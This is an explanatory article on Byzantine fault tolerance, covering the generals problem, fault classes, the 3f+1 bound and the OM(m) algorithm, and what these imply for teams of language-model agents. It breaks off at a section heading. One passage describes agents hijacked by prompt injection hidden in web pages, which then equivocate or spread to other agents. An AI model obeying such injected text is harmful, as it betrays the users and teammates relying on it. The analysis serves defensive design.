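# Byzantine-resilient consensus and what it guarantees for teams of AI agents

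## What is the Byzantine generals problem?

The Byzantine generals problem is the problem of how a group can agree on one decision by exchanging messages when some members may lie, and may tell different members different things. It comes from distributed computing, the branch of computer science that studies machines that work together and learn about each other only through messages. Designers of airliner flight controls and some blockchains use solutions to it. The group's members, or participants, can be computers, robots, AI agents or the generals in the story that gave the problem its name. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ask whether the classical theory applies to AI agents.

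### An aircraft that depends on its computers

In the 1970s NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by flying with much less natural stability. Their safety would depend on computers operating the controls, and the crew could not simply take over if the computers failed. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes the system that the research institute SRI designed for this job with NASA funding. It ran each task on several separate computers and took a vote on the results, typically two out of three, so that the working computers would outvote a single broken one.

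Voting of this kind works only if the healthy computers start from the same inputs and keep roughly the same time. Traditionally, each of three clocks read the other two and set itself to the middle of the three values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clock A runs fast and stands at 104, clock B stands at 100, and clock C has failed so that A reads it as 106 while B reads it as 98. The middle of A's three values (100, 104 and 106) is 104, and the middle of B's (98, 100 and 104) is 100, so neither clock corrects itself and the two drift apart until the system fails. A fault with no malice behind it can cause this, such as a degraded pulse that two detectors register at slightly different moments.

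In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) turned the difficulty into a mathematical question. There are n processors, at most f of them faulty, and nobody knows which. Each holds a private value, such as a clock time or a sensor reading, and they communicate only by two-party messages. All the healthy processors must end up with the same list of n values, one for each processor, and the entry for any healthy processor must be its true value. The paper calls this interactive consistency. The entries for faulty processors can be anything, as long as they are the same on every healthy processor's list, and the procedure need not identify which processors are faulty. Once the lists match, each healthy processor can apply the same average or vote and get the same answer. According to the paper, SIFT's designers had at first "naively assumed" that simple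 majority voting would be enough.

Lamport has complained that he often gets unfair credit for inventing the problem. By his account of the 1980 paper, people working on SIFT had formulated it before he arrived at SRI. Shostak found the solution for four processors and the general impossibility result, and Pease extended the solution to any number of faults. A former Boeing employee told Lamport in 1997 that the company's passenger-plane engineers knew of the problem and designed for it, but that those working on its military aircraft and the space station had not understood it in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

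### The generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, introduced the generals two years later. Lamport had noticed how much attention Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers puzzle attracted, and thought this was because it was told as a story. As he recalls in a note on the 1982 paper, he took the generals from an older puzzle, in which two generals must coordinate through messengers who might never arrive. He first made his generals Albanian, because Albania was then so closed that he thought no Albanian would be around to object. His colleague Jack Goldberg realised that Albanians also lived elsewhere, so Lamport made the generals Byzantine instead.

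Several divisions of the Byzantine army have camped outside an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger. Each observes the enemy and forms an opinion, and then they must all agree on a plan, such as to attack or retreat. Some generals may be traitors who want to prevent agreement. Lamport and colleagues look for a procedure that ensures that all loyal generals decide on the same plan and that a small number of traitors cannot cause them to adopt a bad one. They do not define what makes a plan bad.

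If every general sends his opinion to all the others and follows the majority, a single traitor can still split the loyal generals. Suppose there are five generals, one of them a traitor, and the four loyal ones are split two against two. The traitor sends "attack" to the pair who favour attacking and "retreat" to the pair who favour retreating. The first pair count three votes to two for attack, and the second pair count three to two for retreat. All four count correctly, but the traitor has sent them different votes, so only half of the loyal army attacks the city.

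### From a council to a single order

The loyal generals therefore need to hold the same list of votes before they count. Lamport and colleagues require any two loyal generals to use the same value for each general's vote, whether or not that general is loyal. If he is loyal, that value must also be the vote he sent. Without this second requirement, a scheme in which generals check each other's reports could leave every loyal general with a list of only "retreat" votes, even though they had all voted to attack.

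Both requirements concern one sender at a time. It is enough, then, to solve the problem for one general sending one value, and to run the solution n times with each general taking a turn as the sender. The sender becomes a commander, the others become his lieutenants, and his vote becomes an order: use this as my value. The Byzantine generals problem proper is this smaller task. A commander must send an order to n − 1 lieutenants so that two interactive consistency conditions hold:

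- IC1: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- IC2: if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

Let d(i) be the order that lieutenant i finally obeys. IC1 requires that d(i) = d(j) for any two loyal lieutenants i and j. IC2 requires that if the commander is loyal and sends v, then d(i) = v for every loyal lieutenant i. When the commander is loyal, IC1 follows from IC2, because every loyal lieutenant obeys v. When the commander is a traitor, only IC1 applies, so the loyal lieutenants may obey any order as long as they all obey the same one.

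In the five-general example, IC1 ensures that when the traitor acts as commander, the four loyal generals all record the same vote for him. IC2 ensures that they record one another's votes correctly. If the traitor's recorded vote is "attack", all four count three votes to two in favor and attack together. The traitor has still swung the result, but only because the loyal generals were evenly divided, and Lamport and colleagues argue that in that case neither decision can be called bad.

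In a computer, the commander is the unit that supplies an input, such as a radar or a clock, and the lieutenants are the processors that use it. Wiring all the processors to the same sensor does not solve the problem, because a faulty sensor can send a marginal signal that one processor reads as 0 and another as 1.

### What the messengers must deliver

Whether a solution exists depends on what the participants can rely on in their messages. An *oral* message, in the 1982 paper, is one whose contents are wholly under the sender's control, so that a traitor can send anything, including a false report of what somebody else said. The paper makes three assumptions about the message system:

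- A1: every message that a participant sends arrives correctly.
- A2: the receiver of a message knows who sent it.
- A3: the receiver can detect the absence of a message.

Under A1 and A2, a traitor cannot interfere with messages between two other generals or send messages under a false name. A3 covers the case where a traitor sends nothing. A lieutenant who receives no order uses a default, which the paper sets to "retreat".

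Hardware must be designed to meet these assumptions. The lieutenants cannot distinguish a dead communication line from a dead processor at one end of it, so line failures count towards the f faults that the system can tolerate. A2 requires fixed lines between processors, because the nodes of a switching network may also be faulty. A3 requires a time-out, which depends on a known maximum delay and clocks that roughly agree. Suppose a message takes at most μ to produce and deliver, and healthy clocks differ by at most τ. If the sender should have started on the message by time T, the receiver can stop waiting at T + μ + τ on its own clock. Lamport and colleagues concede that keeping the clocks that close is as difficult as the generals problem itself. Under A1 to A3, a solution exists only when more than two thirds of the generals are loyal, but unforgeable signatures remove this limit.

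### The terms

An *honest* participant follows the prescribed procedure, the *protocol*, throughout. A *Byzantine* participant may do anything, including falling silent, sending nonsense, behaving perfectly for an hour and then lying, or colluding with other Byzantine participants. These terms describe behavior regardless of intent, so a patriotic general who accidentally miscounts the votes is Byzantine. *Equivocation* means sending different messages to different participants when the protocol calls for the same one, as the traitor did with his two votes.

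In *broadcast*, one designated sender has a value, such as the commander's order, that must reach all the others alike. In *consensus*, every participant starts with a value and all must settle on one, as the council of generals must. In *What is Consensus?*, Nayak and Abraham (2019) give the requirements in their modern form. Both tasks require *agreement*, meaning that no two honest participants decide on different values, so one loyal general never attacks while another retreats. *Validity* relates the decision to the inputs. In broadcast, if the sender is honest, the honest participants must decide on the sender's value, which is the same condition as IC2. In consensus, if all honest participants start with the same value, they must decide on that value, so four loyal generals who all favour attack will attack, whatever the fifth sends. If the honest participants start with different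 values, this form of validity does not determine which value they should choose. Nayak and Abraham also require *termination*, meaning that every honest participant eventually decides.

Agreement and validity are safety properties, and termination is a liveness property. Lamport introduced the distinction in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), where *safety* means that something will not happen and *liveness* means that something must. Generals who never decide satisfy safety but not liveness. If each general instead tosses a coin and acts on it, termination is guaranteed, but agreement and validity are not. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 2024) credits Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider with showing that every correctness property of a program's execution combines a safety property with a liveness property.

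What a protocol can achieve also depends on how long messages take. In a *synchronous* system, the delay has a known limit. If every messenger arrives within an hour, a general who has heard nothing after an hour knows that nobody sent him anything. The lecture notes *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) divide the execution of such a system into *rounds*. In each round, all participants compute and send messages, and then all the messages arrive. The generals might exchange votes in the first round and report the votes they received in the second. In an *asynchronous* system, every message eventually arrives, but the delay has no limit. A general who is still waiting for a message cannot tell whether the sender is a traitor who never sent it or a loyal general whose messenger is slow.

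Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, defined *partially synchronous* systems, which fall between synchronous and asynchronous ones. In one version, a limit on message delay holds only after some moment, called the global stabilization time (GST), which the participants do not know. Abraham, Efron and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Synchrony variants*, give the form that many current systems use, in which a message sent at time t arrives no later than max(t, GST) + Δ. If Δ is one hour and GST is midnight, a messenger who leaves at 9 p.m. arrives by 1 a.m., and one who leaves at 2 a.m. arrives by 3 a.m. Dwork and colleagues observe that a protocol can be required to be safe however unreliable message delivery is, and to terminate only if the limit eventually holds.

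### What a worst-case guarantee covers

A protocol *tolerates* f Byzantine participants if its requirements hold no matter which members are Byzantine, up to f of them, and no matter what those members do, however unlikely the combination. The attackers may study the protocol before they choose how to behave.

Wensley and colleagues set such a strict standard because the failure rates they needed were too small to measure by testing, so they had to prove reliability mathematically. A proof can leave out a kind of failure only if someone can show that it is improbable enough. Nobody could quantify how often a clock would fail the way clock C does, so their procedure had to survive even behaviour that seemed "unrealistically malicious".

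Such a guarantee holds only if at most f participants are Byzantine and messages behave as the proof assumes. Outside these limits, the protocol may still happen to work if the attackers are clumsy. Testing cannot establish the guarantee, even with a thousand failed attacks, though one successful attack within the limits would refute it. Intuition is also a poor substitute for proof. Lamport and colleagues write that they know of no area of computer science or mathematics where informal reasoning is more likely to lead to errors.

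### Protocols, policies and language-model agents

To prove a result of this kind, we need to know what the honest participants will do. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* describes the standard model, in which each participant is a function that takes its current state and newly arrived messages, and returns a new state and the messages to send. The same inputs always produce the same result, although theorists can extend the model to include coin tosses with stated probabilities. Dwork and colleagues accordingly count a processor as executing correctly if it always correctly follows its protocol, which anyone who has the protocol can check.

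Like a protocol, a *policy* maps what an agent observes to what it does, but the agent learns it through training, and it may never have been written down as rules. Even if the agent has behaved well whenever someone has watched it, the proof requires explicit instructions, which are missing unless the agent is also made to follow a protocol.

A *language-model agent* is a language model prompted to act, exchange messages and make decisions as a member of a team. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) describes experiments in which each agent receives a compact text history and returns a proposed value with a justification. Anand and Pappas give a small Llama model the rules of a consensus game in English. In every round, the model receives the other agents' latest proposals and replies with a whole number from 0 to 50. One rule for the honest agents is to move their value toward the bulk of the other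 proposals. A classical rule might instead sort the numbers, discard the f smallest and the f largest, and average the rest. Given 10, 12, 13, 14 and 40, with f = 1, it always returns 13. "Toward the bulk" allows 12, 13 or 14, and a model that samples its answers may pick a different one on the next run.

In an experiment like this one, an "honest" agent is a model that received the honest prompt, whereas in the theory it is a participant that follows the protocol. A cooperative model that misreads its instructions is honest in the first sense but Byzantine in the second, so it counts toward f, the allowance the designer had set aside for attackers. Anand and Pappas note that the classical theorem proves that a correct algorithm exists, not that an arbitrary policy will reach agreement. It is therefore an open question how many members of a team of language-model agents are honest in the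 theory's sense, and what remains of the guarantees if none of them reliably follows the protocol.

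## In what ways can a participant fail, and what does tolerating each cost?

Without signatures, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f Byzantine participants, so tolerating one liar takes four members and tolerating three takes ten. Most failures do less harm than lying. A computer that loses power, for example, sends nothing false, and a group needs fewer spare members to tolerate its loss. Theorists therefore classify failures by what the faulty participant may still do, and work out a threshold for each class.

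### From silence to lies

*The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, 1993) arranges the usual fault classes so that each contains the milder ones. A participant with a *crash* fault follows the protocol until it halts for good, as a processor does when its power fails. It may halt partway through sending, so only some of the others receive its last message. If it also alerts the others that it has halted, the fault is *fail-stop*, the mildest class.

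A participant with an *omission* fault keeps following the protocol but loses messages. *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (2025) distinguishes sending omissions, receiving omissions and general omissions, which allow both. A loose outgoing cable causes sending omissions, and an overflowing inbox causes receiving omissions. A crash is the special case in which every message is lost from some point on.

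A *timing* fault means acting too early, too late or never, so it includes omissions. NASA's *System Agreement Failures*, a web page of case histories, describes a laboratory example. Researchers fired heavy ions at a controller chip for TTP/C, a data bus designed for cars, and the damaged chip began to transmit slightly off schedule. When it sent a message early, chips with slightly fast clocks accepted the message while chips with slightly slow clocks rejected it. The bus's membership rules then stopped the two groups from communicating.

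*Byzantine* faults include all of these, along with false messages and equivocation. Networked-control engineers, who study robots or sensors that coordinate by exchanging numbers, use an intermediate class. In Koutsoukos's *Resilient Cooperative Control of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012), a *malicious* participant can change its value arbitrarily but must send the same value to all its neighbours. An altimeter that reads 300 metres too high to every flight computer is malicious in this sense, even if nobody has tampered with it. The class fits radio, where everyone in range hears the same transmission. It does not contain every omission fault, because a message that reaches only some neighbours breaks the rule that all must receive the same value.

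### What each class costs

The table assumes that every participant can reach every other directly and that nobody signs messages. Most of its thresholds come from Dwork and colleagues and from Decentralized Thoughts (2021), a blog on distributed computing.

| Fault class | Timing model | Participants needed | For f = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Synchronous | f + 1 | 4 |
| Crash | Partially synchronous | 2f + 1 | 7 |
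| Omission, only honest participants must agree | Synchronous | f + 1 | 4 |
| Omission, faulty participants must agree too | Synchronous | 2f + 1 | 7 |
| Omission | Partially synchronous | 2f + 1 | 7 |
| Timing, with late messages discarded and faulty participants bound to agree | Synchronous | 2f + 1 | 7 |
| Malicious (same wrong value to all) | Synchronous | 2f + 1 | 7 |
| Malicious, approximate agreement | Asynchronous | 3f + 1 | 10 |
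| Byzantine | Synchronous | 3f + 1 | 10 |
| Byzantine | Partially synchronous | 3f + 1 | 10 |
| Any class, exact agreement without coin tosses | Asynchronous | No number is enough | – |

Crash faults are relatively easy to tolerate because every message that arrives is true. In a synchronous system where at most f participants crash, the participants can spend f + 1 rounds repeating everything they have heard so far. At least one of those rounds passes without a crash, and after it all the survivors hold the same set of values. They can then agree by applying any fixed rule, such as taking the smallest value. This works even if only one participant survives, but it takes time, and no protocol can avoid f + 1 rounds in the worst case.

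Tolerating crashes takes more participants under partial synchrony, because a crashed participant looks just like a slow one. Suppose there are four participants, f is 2, and no message passes between two pairs of them for a long time. Each pair must allow that the other two may have crashed, so it must eventually decide alone. One pair may then attack while the other retreats, even though all four are honest. With five participants, any two groups of three that could decide share at least one member.

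The same split can happen in a synchronous system if one pair has omission faults and loses every message to and from the other. The faulty pair cannot tell that it is faulty, so it also decides. The split is acceptable if only honest participants must agree, but a database that answers customers from any of its copies needs an honest majority to prevent it. *Scalable datacenter replication with mostly-synchronous consensus on hardware* (2026) applies this threshold to late messages, which its protocol discards and counts as omissions. If more than f participants are faulty, the protocol may block, but it still won't make a wrong decision.

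In the malicious class, the traitor among the five generals can no longer send "attack" to one pair and "retreat" to the other. The loyal generals all receive the same votes and get the same count, so an honest majority is enough to secure validity. *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (2019) confirms that 2f + 1 fully connected participants suffice. If message delays have no limit, however, participants can't wait for all the votes and may act on different subsets. *Asynchronous Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (2019) proves that the requirement then returns to 3f + 1, even if the decisions only need to be close to each other.

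### Counting several classes at once

If a designer treats every fault as Byzantine, groups of four, five and six participants all tolerate only one fault. Going from four to five or six adds participants that can fail without letting the group tolerate more faults.

Thambidurai and Park (1988), in *Interactive consistency with multiple failure modes*, counted three kinds of fault separately. Let b be the number of *benign* faults, where everyone can see that the message is missing or corrupt. Let s be the number of *symmetric* faults, where everyone receives the same wrong value, and a the number of *asymmetric* faults, which are the Byzantine ones. Their condition is

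n > 2a + 2s + b + r

where r depends on the algorithm. In theirs, it is the number of rounds of relaying after the sender's first message, and must be at least a. A benign participant costs one place, its own, since the others leave it out of the vote. A symmetric one costs two, because it takes an honest vote to cancel the false one. An asymmetric one costs two and also forces another round of relaying, so it costs three in all, and with Byzantine faults alone the condition becomes the familiar n > 3a.

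With six participants and r = 1, the sum 2a + 2s + b can be at most 4, so the group can tolerate one Byzantine and one symmetric fault, one Byzantine and two benign faults, or two symmetric faults.

The formula was correct, but the algorithm published with it had a flaw. Lincoln and Rushby (1993), in *A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*, found that it can fail with five participants, when the sender has a benign fault and one of the four receivers is Byzantine. The three honest receivers get nothing from the sender and tell each other so, while the Byzantine receiver sends each of them a different made-up value. The algorithm discards all error marks before the vote, so each honest receiver is left with only the made-up value it was sent, and they disagree. The corrected algorithm counts a report of having received an error as a vote, so three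 such reports outvote the made-up value. Lincoln and Rushby had written a convincing informal proof of a repair that did not work, and they reached the correct algorithm only by using a mechanical proof checker.

Their model also defines benign faults strictly. A participant that crashes halfway through sending counts as Byzantine, because some receivers have its value and others have an error. More recent work counts lost messages as separate kinds of fault. *Zombies and Ghosts* shows that agreement without signatures is possible if the total number of participants is greater than the sum of three times the number of Byzantine participants, the number that lose outgoing messages, and the number that lose incoming messages. Tolerating one fault of each kind therefore takes six participants, while tolerating three Byzantine faults would take ten.

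### Two failures in service

On 13 May 2008, technicians were loading fuel into a space shuttle for mission STS-124 when one of its four main computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with the remaining two, and during troubleshooting those two disagreed with each other. According to NASA, all four computers were healthy. The fault was a cracked diode in a unit that passed data to them. It shortened some electrical pulses, and whether a computer registered a short pulse depended on its receiver's sensitivity. As the crack widened, more receivers missed more bits. Four computers were enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault, but the shuttle's fault-handling software was not designed for this kind.

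Driscoll, Hall and Sivencrona collected failures of this sort in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance, from Theory to Reality* (2003) because they found that many designers of critical systems still misunderstood them. One series of incidents nearly grounded a type of fly-by-wire airliner. In *A real-world Byzantine failure* (2021), Driscoll complained that the usual fix after such an incident makes the particular trigger rarer but leaves the underlying problem in place.

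Engineers can also mistake a simpler fault for a Byzantine one. On 2 November 2020, a network switch at the internet company Cloudflare partially failed for six minutes. One of three machines that kept a shared record could no longer reach the leader, though it could still reach the third machine. It kept calling elections and voting for itself, while the third machine voted for the old leader, and the record accepted no changes until the switch recovered. Other software mistook two healthy databases for dead ones and replaced them, and a bug slowed the recovery. Customers had trouble for six hours and 33 minutes. In *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, Lianza and Snook blamed a Byzantine fault because the machines had conflicting views of the cluster. No machine had sent anything false, however, and they later added a postscript saying readers had pointed out that this was an omission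 fault, which less demanding protocols can tolerate. Three machines are enough to tolerate one omission fault, but only with a protocol designed to handle it.

### Where agent failures belong

An AI agent whose process has died has crashed. If the software that runs the team tells the other agents about the crash, the fault is fail-stop. An agent that answers late has a timing fault, which becomes an omission once the others continue without its answer. If an agent's message history grows too long and the software cuts off the beginning, the model behaves as though it had never received those messages, which is a receiving omission.

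Lateness can be worse than it looks if a different agent is late each time. The thresholds assume that the same f participants are faulty throughout, so a designer who sets f = 1 because only one agent times out at a time has undercounted the faulty agents. Gafni and Losa (2023), in *Time Is Not a Healer, but It Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20*, prove that no protocol without randomness can guarantee consensus in a synchronous system where nobody crashes, but in every round one participant, not always the same one, may fail to deliver some of its messages.

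An agent that gives everyone the same false answer belongs in the malicious class. It is easier to tolerate than an equivocating agent only if something, such as a shared transcript, forces it to send everyone the same message. If the software prompts the model separately for each colleague, the agent may equivocate by giving each one a different wrong answer. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) count both agents that break the protocol and agents that follow it but answer wrongly as Byzantine, because their colleagues cannot tell them apart. This is the cautious choice, although they note that an agent that is only mistaken may correct itself in a later round.

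An agent hijacked by injected instructions, such as text hidden in a web page that the model obeys as if its user had written it, is fully Byzantine, because the attacker may be able to choose what the agent sends to whom. The number of compromised agents can also grow as one infects another, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). Classical guarantees still cover participants that turn bad late, as long as the total stays within f, so the survey goes too far in concluding that these guarantees do not apply to such networks. However, nobody may be able to name an f that an infection will not exceed.

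### Too mild or too severe

A protocol that assumes milder failures than those that occur can lose its guarantee entirely. In the crash protocol, participants repeat what they have heard and choose the smallest value. A single liar can break agreement, however large the team is, by waiting until the last round and sending a very small number to one colleague, who then decides on it while the others do not.

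Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, make an assumption of this kind. They run the same task on several models, take the majority answer, and justify using 2f + 1 models instead of 3f + 1 by treating wrong answers as crash faults. But a model that answers wrongly still votes, unlike one that has crashed. Using 2f + 1 is still defensible because one central program collects the answers, so no model can tell two voters different things. It would not be enough if the agents had to settle the vote by messaging each other. Their calculation that five models with a 5% error rate produce a wrong majority only 0.11% of the time also depends on the models erring independently.

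Assuming more severe faults than necessary requires more members and a more complex protocol, and for language-model agents every extra member means more model calls. Lianza and Snook argue that a simple protocol with a known, rare weakness is often safer than a complex one that is hard to build correctly, and the flawed hybrid algorithm gives their argument some support. Assuming milder faults may save fewer messages than a designer hopes. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (2023) proves that even with omission faults alone, a weak form of consensus can require at least f²/32 messages, so doubling f quadruples the minimum.

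A hybrid count can reduce the number of agents needed if the designer can enforce the milder fault classes. Suppose seven agents run Lincoln and Rushby's algorithm with one round of relaying, and one agent has been hijacked, one gives everybody the same wrong answer and one has visibly stopped. The condition 7 > 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 holds, whereas tolerating three Byzantine faults would require ten agents. If the last agent instead stops halfway through sending, it counts as Byzantine. The algorithm then needs a second round of relaying, the right-hand side rises to 8, and seven agents are too few.

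## Why must more than two thirds of the participants be honest?

Researchers have proved that, with unsigned messages, a protocol needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f Byzantine participants. The algorithm OM(m) works with exactly that many. For example, one traitor among three generals can prevent agreement, so tolerating one traitor takes four generals.

### Three generals, one traitor

Suppose a loyal commander orders his two lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Loyal lieutenants must obey a loyal commander (condition IC2), so Lieutenant 1 must attack.

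Now suppose the commander is the traitor and both lieutenants are loyal. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and each lieutenant truthfully reports his order to the other. Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat, because the commander who ordered him to retreat may be loyal and the colleague who reported the opposite order may be lying. One loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats, which violates IC1.

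Lamport and colleagues give this argument but advise the reader to be very suspicious of it, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The argument covers only one exchange of reports, but the lieutenants could keep questioning each other, and a traitor would need a consistent answer every time. Pease and colleagues had already addressed this in 1980 by specifying what a traitor should report at every level of "B told me that C told him". They proved that three participants cannot succeed even with infinitely many rounds.

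### Six programs in a ring

In *Easy Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Consensus Problems*, Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986) found a proof that is much easier to picture. Lynch (1989) recalls in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* that it began when she wanted to teach her class a theorem about clocks, could not understand the published proof, and worked out another. Under the theorem, if one of three clocks may be faulty, no procedure can keep the working clocks both close together and within the range of the hardware clocks. SIFT's designers therefore could not have fixed their three-clock system by replacing the middle-value rule with a cleverer one.

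For consensus, the proof starts by assuming that three participants, A, B and C, have a protocol that lets them agree on 0 or 1 despite one traitor. The protocol consists of three programs, each connected to the other two. The next step is to connect two copies of each program in a ring, in the order A, B, C, A′, B′, C′. A, B and C receive the input 1, and A′, B′ and C′ receive the input 0.

Each program is still connected to one program of each of the other two kinds. C, for example, is connected to B and A′, and A′ sends C the kind of messages that A would. All six programs can therefore run normally. The protocol wasn't designed for a ring of six, so we can't assume that they will agree. But any two neighbours in the ring receive messages that they could also receive as the two honest members of an ordinary group of three.

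Take B and C. In a group of three where A is the traitor, A can run the other four programs of the ring on its own machine. It sends B the messages that A sends in the ring, and sends C the messages that A′ sends. B and C receive exactly what they would receive in the ring, so they make the same decisions. Other neighbours give two more cases:

| Honest pair | Their inputs | Traitor | Programs the traitor runs | What the protocol must ensure |
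|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 1 and 1 | A | A′, B′, C′, A | Both decide 1 (validity) |
| A′ and B′ | 0 and 0 | C | C′, A, B, C | Both decide 0 (validity) |
| C and A′ | 1 and 0 | B | B′, C′, A, B | Both decide the same value (agreement) |

All three rows describe the same run of the ring. C must decide 1, A′ must decide 0, and the two must decide the same value. This is impossible, so no such protocol exists.

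The proof makes no assumption about what the messages contain or how many rounds the programs take. It also rules out reliable broadcast among three participants when one is a traitor. If such broadcast were possible, each participant could broadcast its input and all could take the majority of the three values, which would solve consensus.

More than two thirds of the participants must be honest even if an honest participant may answer "don't know". *Crusader agreement* is a weaker task that keeps validity but forbids only opposite decisions, so one honest participant may decide 1 while another answers "don't know". Decentralized Thoughts' *Crusader Agreement with ≤1/3 error is impossible for n≤3f* (2021) points out that the ring argument still applies, because C and A′ decide opposite values, 1 and 0.

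### Larger groups

Nine generals cannot tolerate three traitors, because three generals cannot tolerate one. Lamport and colleagues show this by turning any protocol that works for nine generals into one that works for three. Each of the three generals simulates three of the nine. He gives all three his own opinion as their input, works out what messages each would send, and passes on the ones meant for generals that someone else is simulating.

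If one of the three generals is a traitor, he controls at most three of the nine parts, which the supposed protocol can tolerate. The six parts played by the two loyal generals all reach the same decision. If those two generals started with the same opinion, so did the six parts, and they decide on that opinion. Each loyal general adopts the decision of the parts he plays, so the three generals reach consensus despite a traitor, which we know to be impossible.

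The same argument works for any group of three or more in which n is at most 3f, because we can divide it into three parts with no more than f members each. For example, eight generals with three possible traitors divide into parts of three, three and two. The paper calls the simulated generals Albanian, the nationality Lamport had dropped from the story, and calls the three who simulate them Byzantine.

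### Protocols that toss coins

The ring argument above assumes that the same inputs and messages always lead to the same decision. A protocol in which participants toss coins escapes the contradiction, but it still fails often. Suppose that such a protocol for three participants fails with probability at most ε, whatever the traitor does. If the traitor tosses coins for the programs it runs, the table gives three facts about the ring:

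- C fails to decide 1 with probability at most ε.
- A′ fails to decide 0 with probability at most ε.
- C and A′ disagree with probability at most ε.

At least one of these events happens in every run, because if C decides 1 and A′ decides 0, they disagree. The three probabilities therefore add up to at least 1, so 3ε ≥ 1. Every protocol fails at least a third of the time under at least one of the three attacks in the table.

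When a commander sends an order and a third or more of the participants may be faulty, no protocol can guarantee success with a probability above 2/3. *On the Improbability of Reaching Byzantine Agreements* (Graham and Yao, 1989) reports this result, which goes back to unpublished work by Anna Karlin and Andrew Yao. Three generals can achieve 2/3 if the traitor must choose his messages before he sees what the others send in the same round. If he can see their messages first, the best they can guarantee is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%.

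In Graham and Yao's protocol for a traitor who can look first, the commander sends his order to both lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 obeys with probability 0.618 and otherwise does the opposite, then tells Lieutenant 2 which action he chose. If that action matches the order Lieutenant 2 received, Lieutenant 2 obeys his order. If not, he obeys it with probability 0.618 and otherwise does the opposite.

A traitorous commander who sends opposite orders can make the two lieutenants act differently only if Lieutenant 1 obeys and Lieutenant 2 then follows the order he received, which happens with probability 0.618 × 0.618, or about 38.2%. But this protocol also makes Lieutenant 1 disobey a loyal commander 38.2% of the time, and no aircraft designer would accept failure rates that high.

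When more than two thirds of the participants are honest, randomised protocols, which use coin tosses, reach agreement with probability 1 even if message delays have no limit, as Huang, Pettie and Zhu note in *Byzantine Agreement with Optimal Resilience via Statistical Fraud Detection*.

### Agreeing on roughly the same time

Many tasks need only approximate agreement, but Lamport and colleagues prove that this is no easier to reach than exact agreement. In their example, the commander sends a time of attack. All loyal lieutenants must attack within 10 minutes of one another, and within 10 minutes of the ordered time if the commander is loyal. They show that the commander could use any solution to this problem to send an exact order.

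The commander sends 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant attacks if he ends up with a time of 1:10 or earlier and retreats if he ends up with 1:50 or later. If his time is in between, he asks the other lieutenant what he has decided and does the same. If neither has decided, both retreat.

If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant's time is within 10 minutes of 1:00 or 2:00, so he obeys the order without asking. If the commander is the traitor, both lieutenants are loyal and their times differ by at most 10 minutes, so one cannot have 1:10 or earlier while the other has 1:50 or later. Either they make the same decision without asking, or at least one asks and the other answers truthfully. Three generals would therefore again have solved the original problem despite a traitor. The same simulation argument as before extends the result to larger groups.

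### The algorithm OM(m)

With four generals, two loyal lieutenants can outvote one who lies. Lamport and colleagues build on this in their *oral message* algorithm, OM(m), where m is the number of traitors to tolerate. The algorithm assumes that messages arrive correctly (A1), that receivers know who sent them (A2), and that receivers can detect a missing message (A3).

OM(0) is for a group with no traitors. The commander sends his value to every lieutenant, and each lieutenant uses the value he receives, or "retreat" if he receives nothing. For m greater than 0, OM(m) has three steps:

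1. The commander sends his value to every lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant takes the value he received, or "retreat" if none came, and sends it to the other n − 2 lieutenants. To do so he acts as the commander in a run of OM(m − 1).
3. Each lieutenant now has n − 1 values: his own from step 1 and one from each of the others from step 2. He uses the value that more than half of them share, or "retreat" if there is none.

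With four generals and m = 1, step 2 is a single round of reports. The table shows what happens when the traitor is Lieutenant 3 and when it is the commander.

| Traitor | Lieutenant | Order from commander | Reports from the other two | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |
| Commander | 1 | attack | retreat, attack | attack |
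| Commander | 2 | retreat | attack, attack | attack |
| Commander | 3 | attack | attack, retreat | attack |

When Lieutenant 3 lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two correct values out of three. When the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they report truthfully, hold the same three values and take the same majority. Even if he sends three different orders, such as "attack", "retreat" and "wait", they all find no majority and retreat.

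One round of reports is not enough against two traitors. Suppose seven generals use OM(1), and the traitors are the commander and Lieutenant 6. The commander sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1, 2 and 3 and "retreat" to Lieutenants 4 and 5. Lieutenant 6 then reports receiving "attack" to Lieutenant 1 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 2. Lieutenant 1 counts four values for attack and two for retreat, so he attacks. Lieutenant 2 counts three of each and, with no majority, retreats.

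Lieutenant 6 gave the other lieutenants conflicting reports of his order, just as the commander gave conflicting orders. OM(2) deals with this problem by treating Lieutenant 6's report as a new order. The other five lieutenants tell one another what he told them and take a majority, so they all record the same report from him.

### Why it works

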